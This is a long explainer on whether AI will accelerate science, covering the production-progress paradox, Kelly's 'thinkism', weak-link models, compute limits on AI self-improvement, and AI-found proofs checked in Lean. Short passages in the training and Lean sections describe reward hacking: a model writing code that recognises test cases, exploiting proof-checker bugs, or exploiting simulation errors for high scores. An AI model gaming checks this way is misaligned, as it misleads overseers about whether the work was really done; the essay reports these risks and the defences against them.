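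Data on the economy as a whole are less informative. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan discussed an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, who found the economy so far consistent with AI being a normal technology, since growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. But people who expect rapid acceleration think the big effects will come after AI can do most of a scientist's thinking, so these figures fit their view as well.

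They also have a good answer to the comparison with electricity. Thousands of factories had to rebuild before electricity raised measured productivity, but one laboratory can make a discovery and everyone else can read about it the next day. A company with science-capable AI could use it in its own laboratories without persuading any hospital or university to change. Scientists can also be quick to adopt a tool that solves a problem they have, as they did with AlphaFold.

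This reply is convincing for findings but less so for products in use. A cure still has to pass through hospitals, insurers and regulators, where the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe are worst. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. But they think AI researchers are nowhere near achieving self-improvement, and that outside limits would remain even if they did.

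### More papers without more knowledge

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scientists adopt AI too fast. A company that sells a shoddy AI product can lose customers and its reputation, which makes companies careful. Science lacks this restraint, they argue, because researchers take up new tools much faster than journals and universities learn to check the results.

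One argument for gradual discovery rests on what its proponents call the production-progress paradox. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, yet by available measures, progress has stayed level or slowed. If so, using AI to produce papers more easily may add little to knowledge.

Nobody has a direct measure of progress, so Narayanan and Kapoor collect several rough ones. Park and colleagues counted a paper as disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without also citing the work it drew on. The share of disruptive papers has shrunk, and the number of breakthroughs has stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers has risen sharply. Milojević counted the distinct phrases in paper titles, reasoning that new ideas need new words, and found that the number stopped growing in the early 2000s. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to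 compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although science had far more people and money by then. Matt Clancy found that the share of prize-winning work that had appeared within the previous 20 years fell from 90 percent in 1970 to 50 percent in 2015.

All of these measures have problems. Citation habits have changed over the decades, and Park and colleagues' method classifies AlphaFold as not disruptive, which is hard to believe. Prize-winning work may be older only because committees now take longer to recognise a discovery. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that progress has clearly slowed relative to the number of papers, researchers and funding, but that the trend in total progress is less certain.

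A slowdown relative to effort alone does not refute the rapid view, because MacAskill and Moorhouse had already included one in their calculation. They used work by Bloom and colleagues, which Narayanan and Kapoor also cite. The paradox would be much stronger evidence against the rapid view if the volume of papers were itself slowing science.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this is at least part of the explanation. Scientists can read only so many papers a year. According to Chu and Evans, when a field publishes a very large number, its members rely on work that is already famous and are less likely to notice new ideas. Universities also reward long lists of publications, so it's safer for a researcher to write several modest papers than to spend years on a risky idea that might produce one. Narayanan and Kapoor are less persuaded by the usual explanation, that scientists have already made the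 easy discoveries, because new fields such as genetics and computer science keep opening up with easy discoveries of their own. They also say researchers are far from agreeing on the cause.

AI could make several of these problems worse. It makes papers easier to write, and it produces errors that reviewers rarely catch. Narayanan and Kapoor report that mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields even before chatbots became common. None of the more than 400 papers on using AI to diagnose COVID-19 led to a clinically useful tool. Hao and colleagues found that in six fields, papers using AI were more likely to solve known problems than to raise new ones. According to *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), a piece in *Science*, checking AI-generated papers now takes so much human effort that publishing has become slower and more expensive.

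Even correct results can hurt a field. Early in his career, the mathematician William Thurston proved major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but others found his write-ups hard to follow. People began advising students to avoid the field because he was "cleaning it out". Within a few years, most of its mathematicians had left, although plenty of interesting questions remained. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI could do this on a larger scale by solving problems without giving anyone the understanding needed to go further.

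One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the argument is about AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the AI leaders the essay criticises were talking about very different future AI. That seems right, and it weakens the argument considerably. If new ideas go unnoticed because scientists have too little time to read, an AI that reads every paper could find them. It could also check code and data that no human reviewer would open, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention two projects that already use AI to look for errors in papers. In a deserted field like Thurston's, science-capable AI could build on results that people don't understand, so discovery might continue without them.

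That depends on the AI's judgment. An AI that prefers famous papers, as Google Scholar's rankings seem to, would make new ideas even harder to find. Someone also still has to decide which of the AI's findings are worth testing in a laboratory. The paradox is therefore a good reason to distrust counts of AI-written papers, and a serious problem for science over the next few years. It is a weaker guide to what happens once AI can do most of a scientist's thinking.

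### "Thinkism"

The argument from experiments is older than large language models. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made it in 2008 in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He attacked the idea of the Singularity, a moment when AI smarter than people starts to improve itself and soon solves every technical problem. Kelly agreed that such AI was probably possible and might well exist by 2045, but he said "not much" would happen the day after it appeared.

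In one story told by believers in the Singularity, an AI works out protein folding in a few hours and emails orders to laboratories that make proteins. Two days later the proteins arrive and assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build better machines. Kelly thought this confused intelligence with work. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that clever enough thinking will solve problems.

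His reasoning goes roughly as follows. Nobody has enough data to explain how cells age, and only experiments can supply what's missing. An AI couldn't get the answer by reading everything that scientists have published, or by thinking about what the missing data might look like. Nobody can rush an experiment on living things, since a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed.

Physics has a similar problem. Kelly says that even if the best physicists became 1,000 times smarter, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He expects computer simulations of cells to help, and they can run much faster than real cells. But researchers have to test a simulation against real cells before they can trust it, and that test can go only as fast as the cells do.

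In a later post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly adds that science also needs imagination and persistence, and he expects people to supply them. This part of his argument has held up less well. Persistence, in particular, no longer seems distinctively human now that AI agents can work on a problem for very long stretches.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI's own learning. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of games against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. That took over two decades because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even stricter limits where new knowledge requires experiments on people, such as tests of drugs or economic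 policies. They think societies probably won't let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly, and shouldn't.

The protein story has since come partly true, and the result gives both sides some support. AlphaFold's predictions show what thinking, or at least computing, can achieve, but they depend on experiments that laboratories had already done.

Amodei accepts most of Kelly's premises, and his own list of limits includes slow experiments and missing data. He can accept them because Kelly was arguing against discoveries that arrive within days. Kelly had "no doubt" that AI would speed science up and hoped the effect would be significant. Kelly's claim that discovery can't be instant doesn't rule out a tenfold speedup, because a decade leaves room for many experiments, even slow ones.

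The tenfold claim depends on how much of the time between discoveries goes into experiments that nobody can speed up. If most of it does, Kelly's point is nearly decisive. But scientists also lose years to experiments that were never going to be informative, to waiting for money, and to overlooking important results, such as the early findings on CRISPR. AI could recover some of that time without making cells grow faster.

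Kelly predicted that something as difficult as immortality would take "many generations of experiments" on living organisms. He didn't say how many, or how much researchers could shorten each one. A better early sign of ageing might let them end a mouse study after months instead of years, but they would first have to show that the sign predicts how long the mice live, which means waiting for some mice to grow old.

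## How faster thinking becomes faster science

When AI speeds up thinking but not experiments, the effect on science depends on how the two combine. A few simple formulas show how much this matters.

### If every step stays in place

The simplest formula comes from computing, where engineers call it Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share p of it go s times as fast. The accelerated work now takes p/s, and everything else still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the overall speedup:

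speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If desk research takes up 40 percent of a project's time and AI does it 100 times as fast, the project takes 0.6 + 0.004 = 0.604 of its original time, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Making the AI even faster would add almost nothing, because the other 60 percent of the work would still take as long as before. Desk research would have to take up about 91 percent of the original time for the same AI to make the whole project ten times as fast.

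Blekhman applies the law to biomedical research. He supposes that reviewing the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5 percent of a project's time. If AI does both 100 times as fast, the project gets just under 5 percent shorter, which saves about six months in ten years. He thinks other steps cause the real delays. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and researchers may need many months to breed mice with the right genes.

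His arithmetic is right, but the 5 percent is an assumption and covers only two tasks. Data analysis and writing are also desk research, and so is much of the work of grant panels, ethics boards and peer reviewers. AI could speed up some of that if institutions let it. But even if these tasks raised the share to 40 percent, the project would go only 1.7 times as fast.

The law concerns each stage's share of the total time, so counting stages can mislead. Four of the seven stages in the Robin project were desk research, but a single clinical trial can take longer than all four combined.

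### Using thinking in place of experiments

Amdahl's law does not account for scientists thinking harder in order to run fewer experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose thinking becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to experiments. If the elasticity is 2, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will raise its ratio of thinking to experiments by 2 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, it will raise the ratio by only half a percent, because extra thinking is of little use without experiments to go with it.

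A production function is a formula that turns inputs into output. This one has two inputs, gives them equal weight and has an elasticity of σ (sigma):

output = (½ × thinking^r + ½ × experiments^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of thinking times experiments. Set both inputs to 1 at the start, so that output is also 1. Then multiply thinking by 1,000 and leave experiments alone. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (0.0005 + 0.5), or about 2. Other elasticities give very different results:

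| Elasticity | Output with 1,000 times the thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No ceiling |
| 2 | 266 times | No ceiling |

These values are illustrative, since real research doesn't come with equal weights and nobody knows the right elasticity for science as a whole. The table shows how two people can agree about the AI and still expect very different rates of discovery. Below an elasticity of 1, thinking and experiments are complements, and a fixed supply of experiments limits output. With equal weights, for example, even unlimited thinking can't raise output tenfold unless the elasticity is above about 0.77. Above 1, they are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for almost any shortage of experiments.

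Running more experiments raises the limit on the gains from additional thinking. At an elasticity of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in thinking would produce a tenfold gain if the experimental input also rose about fivefold. Someone who believes that thinking and experiments are strong complements can therefore still expect rapid acceleration, if they also expect laboratories to run far more experiments or learn more from each one.

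Amdahl's law is the special case of this formula in which the elasticity is 0.5 and the weight on thinking plays the role of p, the share of time that AI accelerates. Benjamin Jones (2025) points out the connection in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* and builds a larger model on it.

### Weak links

Jones starts from Amodei's phrase "marginal returns to intelligence". He divides research into many tasks, some done by people and others by machines. He counts microscopes and centrifuges as machines, along with AI. In his model, a laboratory spends a fixed budget to make the fastest progress possible. In his main examples, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and a third of the budget initially goes to machines.

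In this model, the speed of research depends more on how many tasks AI can do than on how far it surpasses people at each of them. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If they also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, it would go at most 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90 percent, at most 225 times. However good machines become, a tenfold speedup requires them to take over about half of the human tasks.

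Jones's ceilings are higher than Amdahl's law would give because his laboratory can shift money from thinking to experiments. In the two-input example, suppose half the budget goes to thinking, which then becomes almost free. If the laboratory spends the savings on experiments, whose price hasn't changed, it can run twice as many, and output rises fourfold instead of twofold.

The figure of 225, however, assumes that all the machines become infinitely productive, including the microscopes and centrifuges. When Jones assumes instead that AI improves only half of the machine tasks and none of the human tasks, his first ceiling falls from 2.25 to 1.44.

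Jones has some evidence for an elasticity of 0.5. Ahmadpoor and Jones studied hundreds of scientific and technological fields in 2019 and found that different people's contributions were complements in all of them, with a value of around 0.5 for the median field. Thinking and experiments may combine differently, however. Jones also notes that his computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. This is a good argument against expecting much from one superhuman skill, but it is less convincing against AI that can do most of a scientist's thinking.

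Economists call models of this kind weak-link models, because the slowest tasks limit the total. Chad Jones uses the same reasoning to estimate a 50 percent gain for the whole economy, applying Amdahl's law with a share of one third: 1 ÷ (1 − ⅓) = 1.5. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

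In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how long that might take. They find that in the United States, machines have improved at a typical task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. The gain from automating a task therefore grows over time. In their simulation, automation gradually spreads through both ordinary production and research. Agrawal and colleagues report that output in the simulation is 4 percent above its old path after 20 years and 19 percent above it after 40.

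Those figures are small for a technology that eventually does research. Jones and Tonetti call them preliminary and base them on past automation, so the forecast will be too low if AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did. The forecast also covers the whole economy, where a better drug or battery still has to get past many other weak links before it adds to output.

### Discovery as a search

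The weak-link models treat an experiment as one more task, while Agrawal and colleagues look more closely at how thinking contributes to experiments. They describe discovery as a search in four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They multiply the productivities of the four stages to get the productivity of science.

Their example is a team looking for a small molecule that will bind to a malfunctioning protein. The team first combines existing ideas to work out what sort of molecule might do this. Even 20 ideas can be combined in more than a million ways, so a good sense of which combinations to ignore is valuable. Next, an AI model proposes particular molecules. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the team should expect to run about 1,000 tests. If a better model raises the chance to 1 in 10, the team should expect to run about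 ten, which is 99 percent fewer, even though each test takes as long as before.

This model is the clearest account of how thinking can replace experiments, and it is more favorable to the rapid view than the weak-link models are. Because it multiplies the stages together, making designs 100 times as likely to succeed has the same effect as testing 100 times as fast. In that respect, the model behaves as if the elasticity of substitution were 1.

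Better design has a different kind of limit, because no design can have more than a 100 percent chance of success. If one candidate in 1,000 works, better design could raise a field's productivity up to a thousandfold, but if half already work, it could at most double it. Fields with many wasted experiments therefore have the most to gain from better thinking.

Agrawal and colleagues simplify in two ways that make AI look more useful. They treat every test as decisive, although a molecule that binds well in a dish may do nothing in a patient. They also measure output per scientist, which can rise when a smaller team does the same work, even if the discovery comes no sooner.

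They cite some evidence that better predictions increase the demand for laboratory work. A 2024 study by Cavalli found that after AlphaFold appeared, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret its predictions. This fits the idea that prediction and testing are complements, at least in the short run. The extra hiring doesn't show that progress was slow, since a laboratory with better leads has good reason to expand.

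### What the formulas leave out

Amdahl's law assumes that a project keeps all its slow steps. In the earlier example, desk research takes up 40 percent of the time and AI does it 100 times as fast, which gives a speedup of 1.7. If the AI also chose experiments so well that half of the remaining work became unnecessary, the speedup would be 3.3. In Blekhman's example, faster desk research alone gives a speedup of 1.05, and halving everything else as well raises it to 2.1. AI that can also recognize which experiments to abandon is therefore much more useful than AI that is only fast.

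Laboratories can also change their methods. An elasticity measured over a year or two mostly reflects what people can do with their existing equipment and habits. Given longer, they can reorganise their work around whatever has become easier to get. Blekhman mentions a start-up called Capable, which says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours, mainly because it rebuilt its laboratory around speed. He takes this as evidence that the laboratory was the bottleneck. That seems right, but the example also shows that a bottleneck needn't be permanent.

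The two-input formula also leaves out a factor that supports the gradual view. It counts experiments but doesn't account for whether they can run at the same time. Suppose a problem needs ten rounds of experiments, each round takes three months, and nobody can design a round until the previous one is finished. The work takes 30 months, whether the laboratory runs one experiment per round or 1,000. Running more experiments per round might reduce the number of rounds needed, but each round would still take three months.

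Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, identify a flaw in applying a standard growth formula to AI research. If the number of AI researchers rises fast enough, the formula predicts almost infinite progress almost at once. They argue that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a celebrated AI researcher, couldn't achieve that in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

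### Does computing power limit AI research?

AI research is a useful test case because its experiments run on computers. Researchers change a training method, train a model with it and see whether the model gets better. They don't have to wait for cells to grow, but they need a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10 percent to the final training of its products.

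AI already does much of the work of research. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents write code, run experiments and in some projects test their own ideas, while people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. The dispute is about what would happen if AI did all of it and the supply of chips stayed the same. Some people expect AI to keep improving its own algorithms at an accelerating pace. Sceptics reply that researchers have to test ideas to learn which ones work, and that they will run short of the computing power to do so.

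Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that its author describes as rough, quantifies the sceptical argument before disputing it. Economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. If labour and capital are weighted equally, these estimates imply that unlimited AI labour could make AI software improve between 2 and 100 times as fast. One estimate for American manufacturing, 0.7, implies a ceiling of five or six times.

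The note gives several reasons to think AI research is less constrained than manufacturing:

- The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, but automated research could multiply labour by many thousands.
- They tell us what happens when a company adds workers, not when its workers become smarter.
- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a company can run more of them on the same chips.
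- Researchers can often learn from small experiments, and they can stop unpromising ones early.

A sceptic might answer that small experiments are a poor guide to the largest models, so only experiments near full size count. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run fewer experiments near full size than it could ten years earlier, yet algorithms kept improving. This is strong evidence that progress doesn't depend on large experiments alone, but weaker evidence that they don't matter, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and may have partly made up for having fewer large experiments.

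Forethought guesses that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1, which would let AI software improve at least 30 times as fast before computing power became a hard limit.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from what AI companies did. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using much more computing power per researcher, the two are probably substitutes. Their data comprise 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

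They got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so computing power and researchers looked like easy substitutes. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The results differ because models kept growing. A unit of computing power became cheaper, but a full-size experiment needed so many more units that its price rose faster than wages.

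The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

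Even at an elasticity of 1, which sets no ceiling, AI research may not keep accelerating by itself. Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research budgets on computing power. At that elasticity, a 1 percent increase in labour alone raises research effort by only about a third of a percent. Their estimates of how strongly research effort improves AI software also fall to a third of their original values, which puts all of them below the level at which each improvement would bring the next one sooner. AI would still speed up research, but the acceleration would fade unless companies kept adding chips.

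More recent evidence comes from Anthropic. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that the company commissioned from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they would previously have in two. It attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) contrasts this with informal reports from Anthropic's staff that AI tools had made them twelve times as productive.

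A twelvefold gain in productivity with only a twofold gain in progress suggests a bottleneck. In the equal-weights formula, 12 times the thinking with the same experiments gives 1.8 times the output at an elasticity of 0.5, and 3.5 times at an elasticity of 1. If AI caused 80 percent of the doubling in progress, AI alone multiplied progress by about 1.8, which almost exactly matches the result at an elasticity of 0.5.

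The match is not yet persuasive, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If the staff were actually three times as productive, an elasticity of 1 would give 1.7 times the output and fit nearly as well. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check which account is closer to the truth.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate, without needing to know the elasticity, how much each improvement in AI must help researchers for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and calculate that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by roughly 15 percent. Anthropic engineers had reported a fourfold gain by spring 2026, after models had improved by 16 points. That is 9 percent per point,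 which is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that AI companies will cross the threshold soon.

A direct experiment would be more informative than any of these calculations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then compare their progress. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. Companies could also ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which would be cheaper still. Researchers and computing power would be strong complements if doubling either alone did little but doubling both doubled progress.

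If the results showed a tight limit in AI research, they would suggest an even tighter one in sciences such as biology. A loose limit would be much weaker evidence about those sciences, because AI researchers can train a smaller model, stop it halfway and try again the same afternoon, which a biologist studying how mice age can't do.

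## Training AI where a computer can check the answer

Automatic checking spares people the work of marking a model's answers in mathematics and programming. It can also make up for a shortage of good human-written text, like the one in the "Plateau" scenario, because the model produces its own training material:

1. Developers give the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a theorem to prove or a program to write.
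2. The model makes many attempts, perhaps a thousand, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
3. A proof checker or a set of software tests accepts or rejects each attempt.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the reasoning in the accepted attempts more likely.
5. The improved model tries again, and moves on to harder problems.

Suppose the model proves a theorem in 3 of its 1,000 attempts. Those three proofs are correct examples that no person had to write or check, and after learning from them the model will probably succeed more often. The checker only separates good attempts from bad ones, without contributing any ideas.

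The method has two weaknesses. If all 1,000 attempts fail, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing, so developers need plenty of hard problems that the model can sometimes solve. A model can also learn to pass the check without doing the task, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. This is harder to do with a proof checker, because a proof has to cover every case.

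Checking also helps after training, when a system is working on a new problem. Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve writes many candidate programs, scores them and builds the next generation from the best. Aletheia, another DeepMind system, uses a language model to look for flaws in a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, then sends the proof back for revision. In February 2026, Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a week, the best result in the First Proof contest. A language model can miss errors, though, so its check of a proof is weaker than a formal one.

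### Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician starts from the definition of an even number as twice a whole number. The two numbers are then 2a and 2b, and their sum is 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number. Each step has to follow from a definition, an earlier theorem or a rule of logic, and Lean rejects the proof if one doesn't. Mathematicians can build on Mathlib, Lean's large shared library of checked mathematics. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives this library as his main reason for using Lean.

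A small program called the kernel checks every proof. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, including some in the kernel, and people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he hasn't seen an AI try this unless asked to. He and others responded to the worry by writing additional independent checkers, since two programs are unlikely to share a bug. His own checker comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

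A more ordinary danger is that the code proves something other than what people think it does. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out tests for AI-written proofs: the formal statement must mean what mathematicians intend, and the code must compile, prove that statement, and not rely on a bug in Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to a passage from Buzzard that theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mastodon, in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

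Writing proofs in Lean can also be tedious. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains why one of OpenAI's results, about programs with very little memory, had no Lean proof when he was writing. One step was very complicated to formalise, though it was so obvious that he had left it out of an earlier explanation. OpenAI released a Lean proof before he published the post.

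### The Navier–Stokes equations

Engineers and weather forecasters use the Navier–Stokes equations to describe how air, water and blood flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to prevent this. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems.

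OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's AI agents found an answer. On September 1, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few easier ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that a fluid always moves smoothly, and others that its motion can break down.

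The breakthrough came when nearly 100 agents worked on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. In about 50 hours, they proved that solutions to these equations can break down. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler proof. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect and pass on each group's most useful ideas. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. They had used about 130 billion tokens, and OpenAI executives told reporters that the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

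The proof describes a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and its energy stays finite throughout. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI turned to the version with an outside force after learning of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work but can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

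### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a row of switches can be set so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and it holds if at least one of those switches is in its named position. The obvious way to solve the problem is to try every setting, but n switches have 2^n settings, so 50 switches already have about a quadrillion.

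Cleverer methods existed, but according to the 1999 Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method must take at least 2^(cn) steps for n switches, where c is fixed and above zero. Adding a certain number of switches would then always double the work. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard too.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from smaller factors, the number of steps is at most

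2^(C × n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

for some constant C. The fraction log log n ÷ √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows. Whatever value of c someone proposes, the new method eventually needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps, so the hypothesis is false.

According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal version of its model Claude found the main algorithm on October 16 using 14 million tokens and no human input. OpenAI's agents used about 9,000 times as many tokens on Navier–Stokes. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation of the 3-SAT result.

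Both companies produced Lean proofs, although OpenAI's covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, confirmed that OpenAI's formal statement correctly expresses the intended claim. He also calculated that the version of the algorithm that achieves the paper's bound is faster than trying every setting only when the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The refutation is therefore validated and of great theoretical interest, but the algorithm has no practical use as it stands.

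### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture that limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. People had a much larger part in this search. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might fit together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The collaboration took months, according to a news report summarised in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

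Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof passed all four of Buzzard's tests. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several checkers accepted the proof.

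### New ideas without new human data

These results strongly support the rapid view's first premise, at least in mathematics. The models went beyond the proofs in their training text without needing more human-written ones. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe how the company trained its model, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from practice with automatic checking. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the clearest example, because two companies' models refuted it independently and Anthropic's did so without human help.

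The models did build on what people had written. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach behind the Navier–Stokes proof, Scientific American reports. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that an earlier OpenAI model, which disproved a well-known conjecture, "did not invent something fundamentally new", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. But human mathematicians also mostly combine and extend known methods, and a new combination that settles a famous problem is original by ordinary standards.

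A better reason for caution is that some of the problems may have been easier than they looked. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks people made little progress on that earlier conjecture partly because they believed it was true. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that experts and students may avoid a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. If AI is working through a stock of neglected problems, progress could slow from its 2026 pace once those are solved.

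*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and, in October, released results on 372 of them, or 9 percent. About 63 percent of those results were full solutions, and many of the rest were special cases. An average result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. At that price, AI can produce an enormous number of theorems even if it fails on most problems.

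Fortnow still believes that P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field, needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. But he admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from even filling in the details of his proofs.

### From mathematics to other sciences

Practice on proofs and programs might make an AI better at biology if it teaches general habits, such as breaking a problem into parts, noticing contradictions and abandoning an approach that isn't working. Google DeepMind expects better reasoning to help agents connect findings from different fields and catch their own errors. It describes how Stanford researcher Gary Peltz looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. In tests on human liver cells, two of the three drugs Co-Scientist picked worked, while neither of the two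 Peltz picked did.

This is encouraging, but five drugs is a tiny sample, and Co-Scientist could draw on extensive published biology. The example doesn't show how much the practice in mathematics contributed. Developers could measure that by training two copies of a model, giving only one extra practice on proofs and code, and comparing how well they predict the results of unpublished experiments.

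Even perfect transfer of reasoning skill would leave the gap that Kelly pointed out, since only experiments can supply missing data. A mathematician, by contrast, can in principle prove a theorem from the axioms and definitions alone. (Learning from experiments is a separate problem, because the results arrive slowly.)

Simulations can replace experiments where scientists know the equations and have enough computing power to solve them, as with the flow of air over a wing. An AI can then try thousands of designs and get a score for each. But a simulation only works out what a theory implies. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that the equations can predict a fluid moving infinitely fast. No real fluid can do this, so the equations can stop describing fluids correctly. Researchers need a different model or a measurement to find out what a real fluid would do where the equations fail.

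The same is true in fundamental physics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* includes a result on the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together. A proof can show that the theory makes mathematical sense, but only experiments can show that it describes nature.

Simulations are also easier to exploit than proof checkers. Any simulation of a cell leaves things out, and an AI that practises against it for long enough may learn to get high scores from its mistakes. Automatic scores therefore become less informative as problems get closer to the physical world:

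| Problem | Source of the score | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
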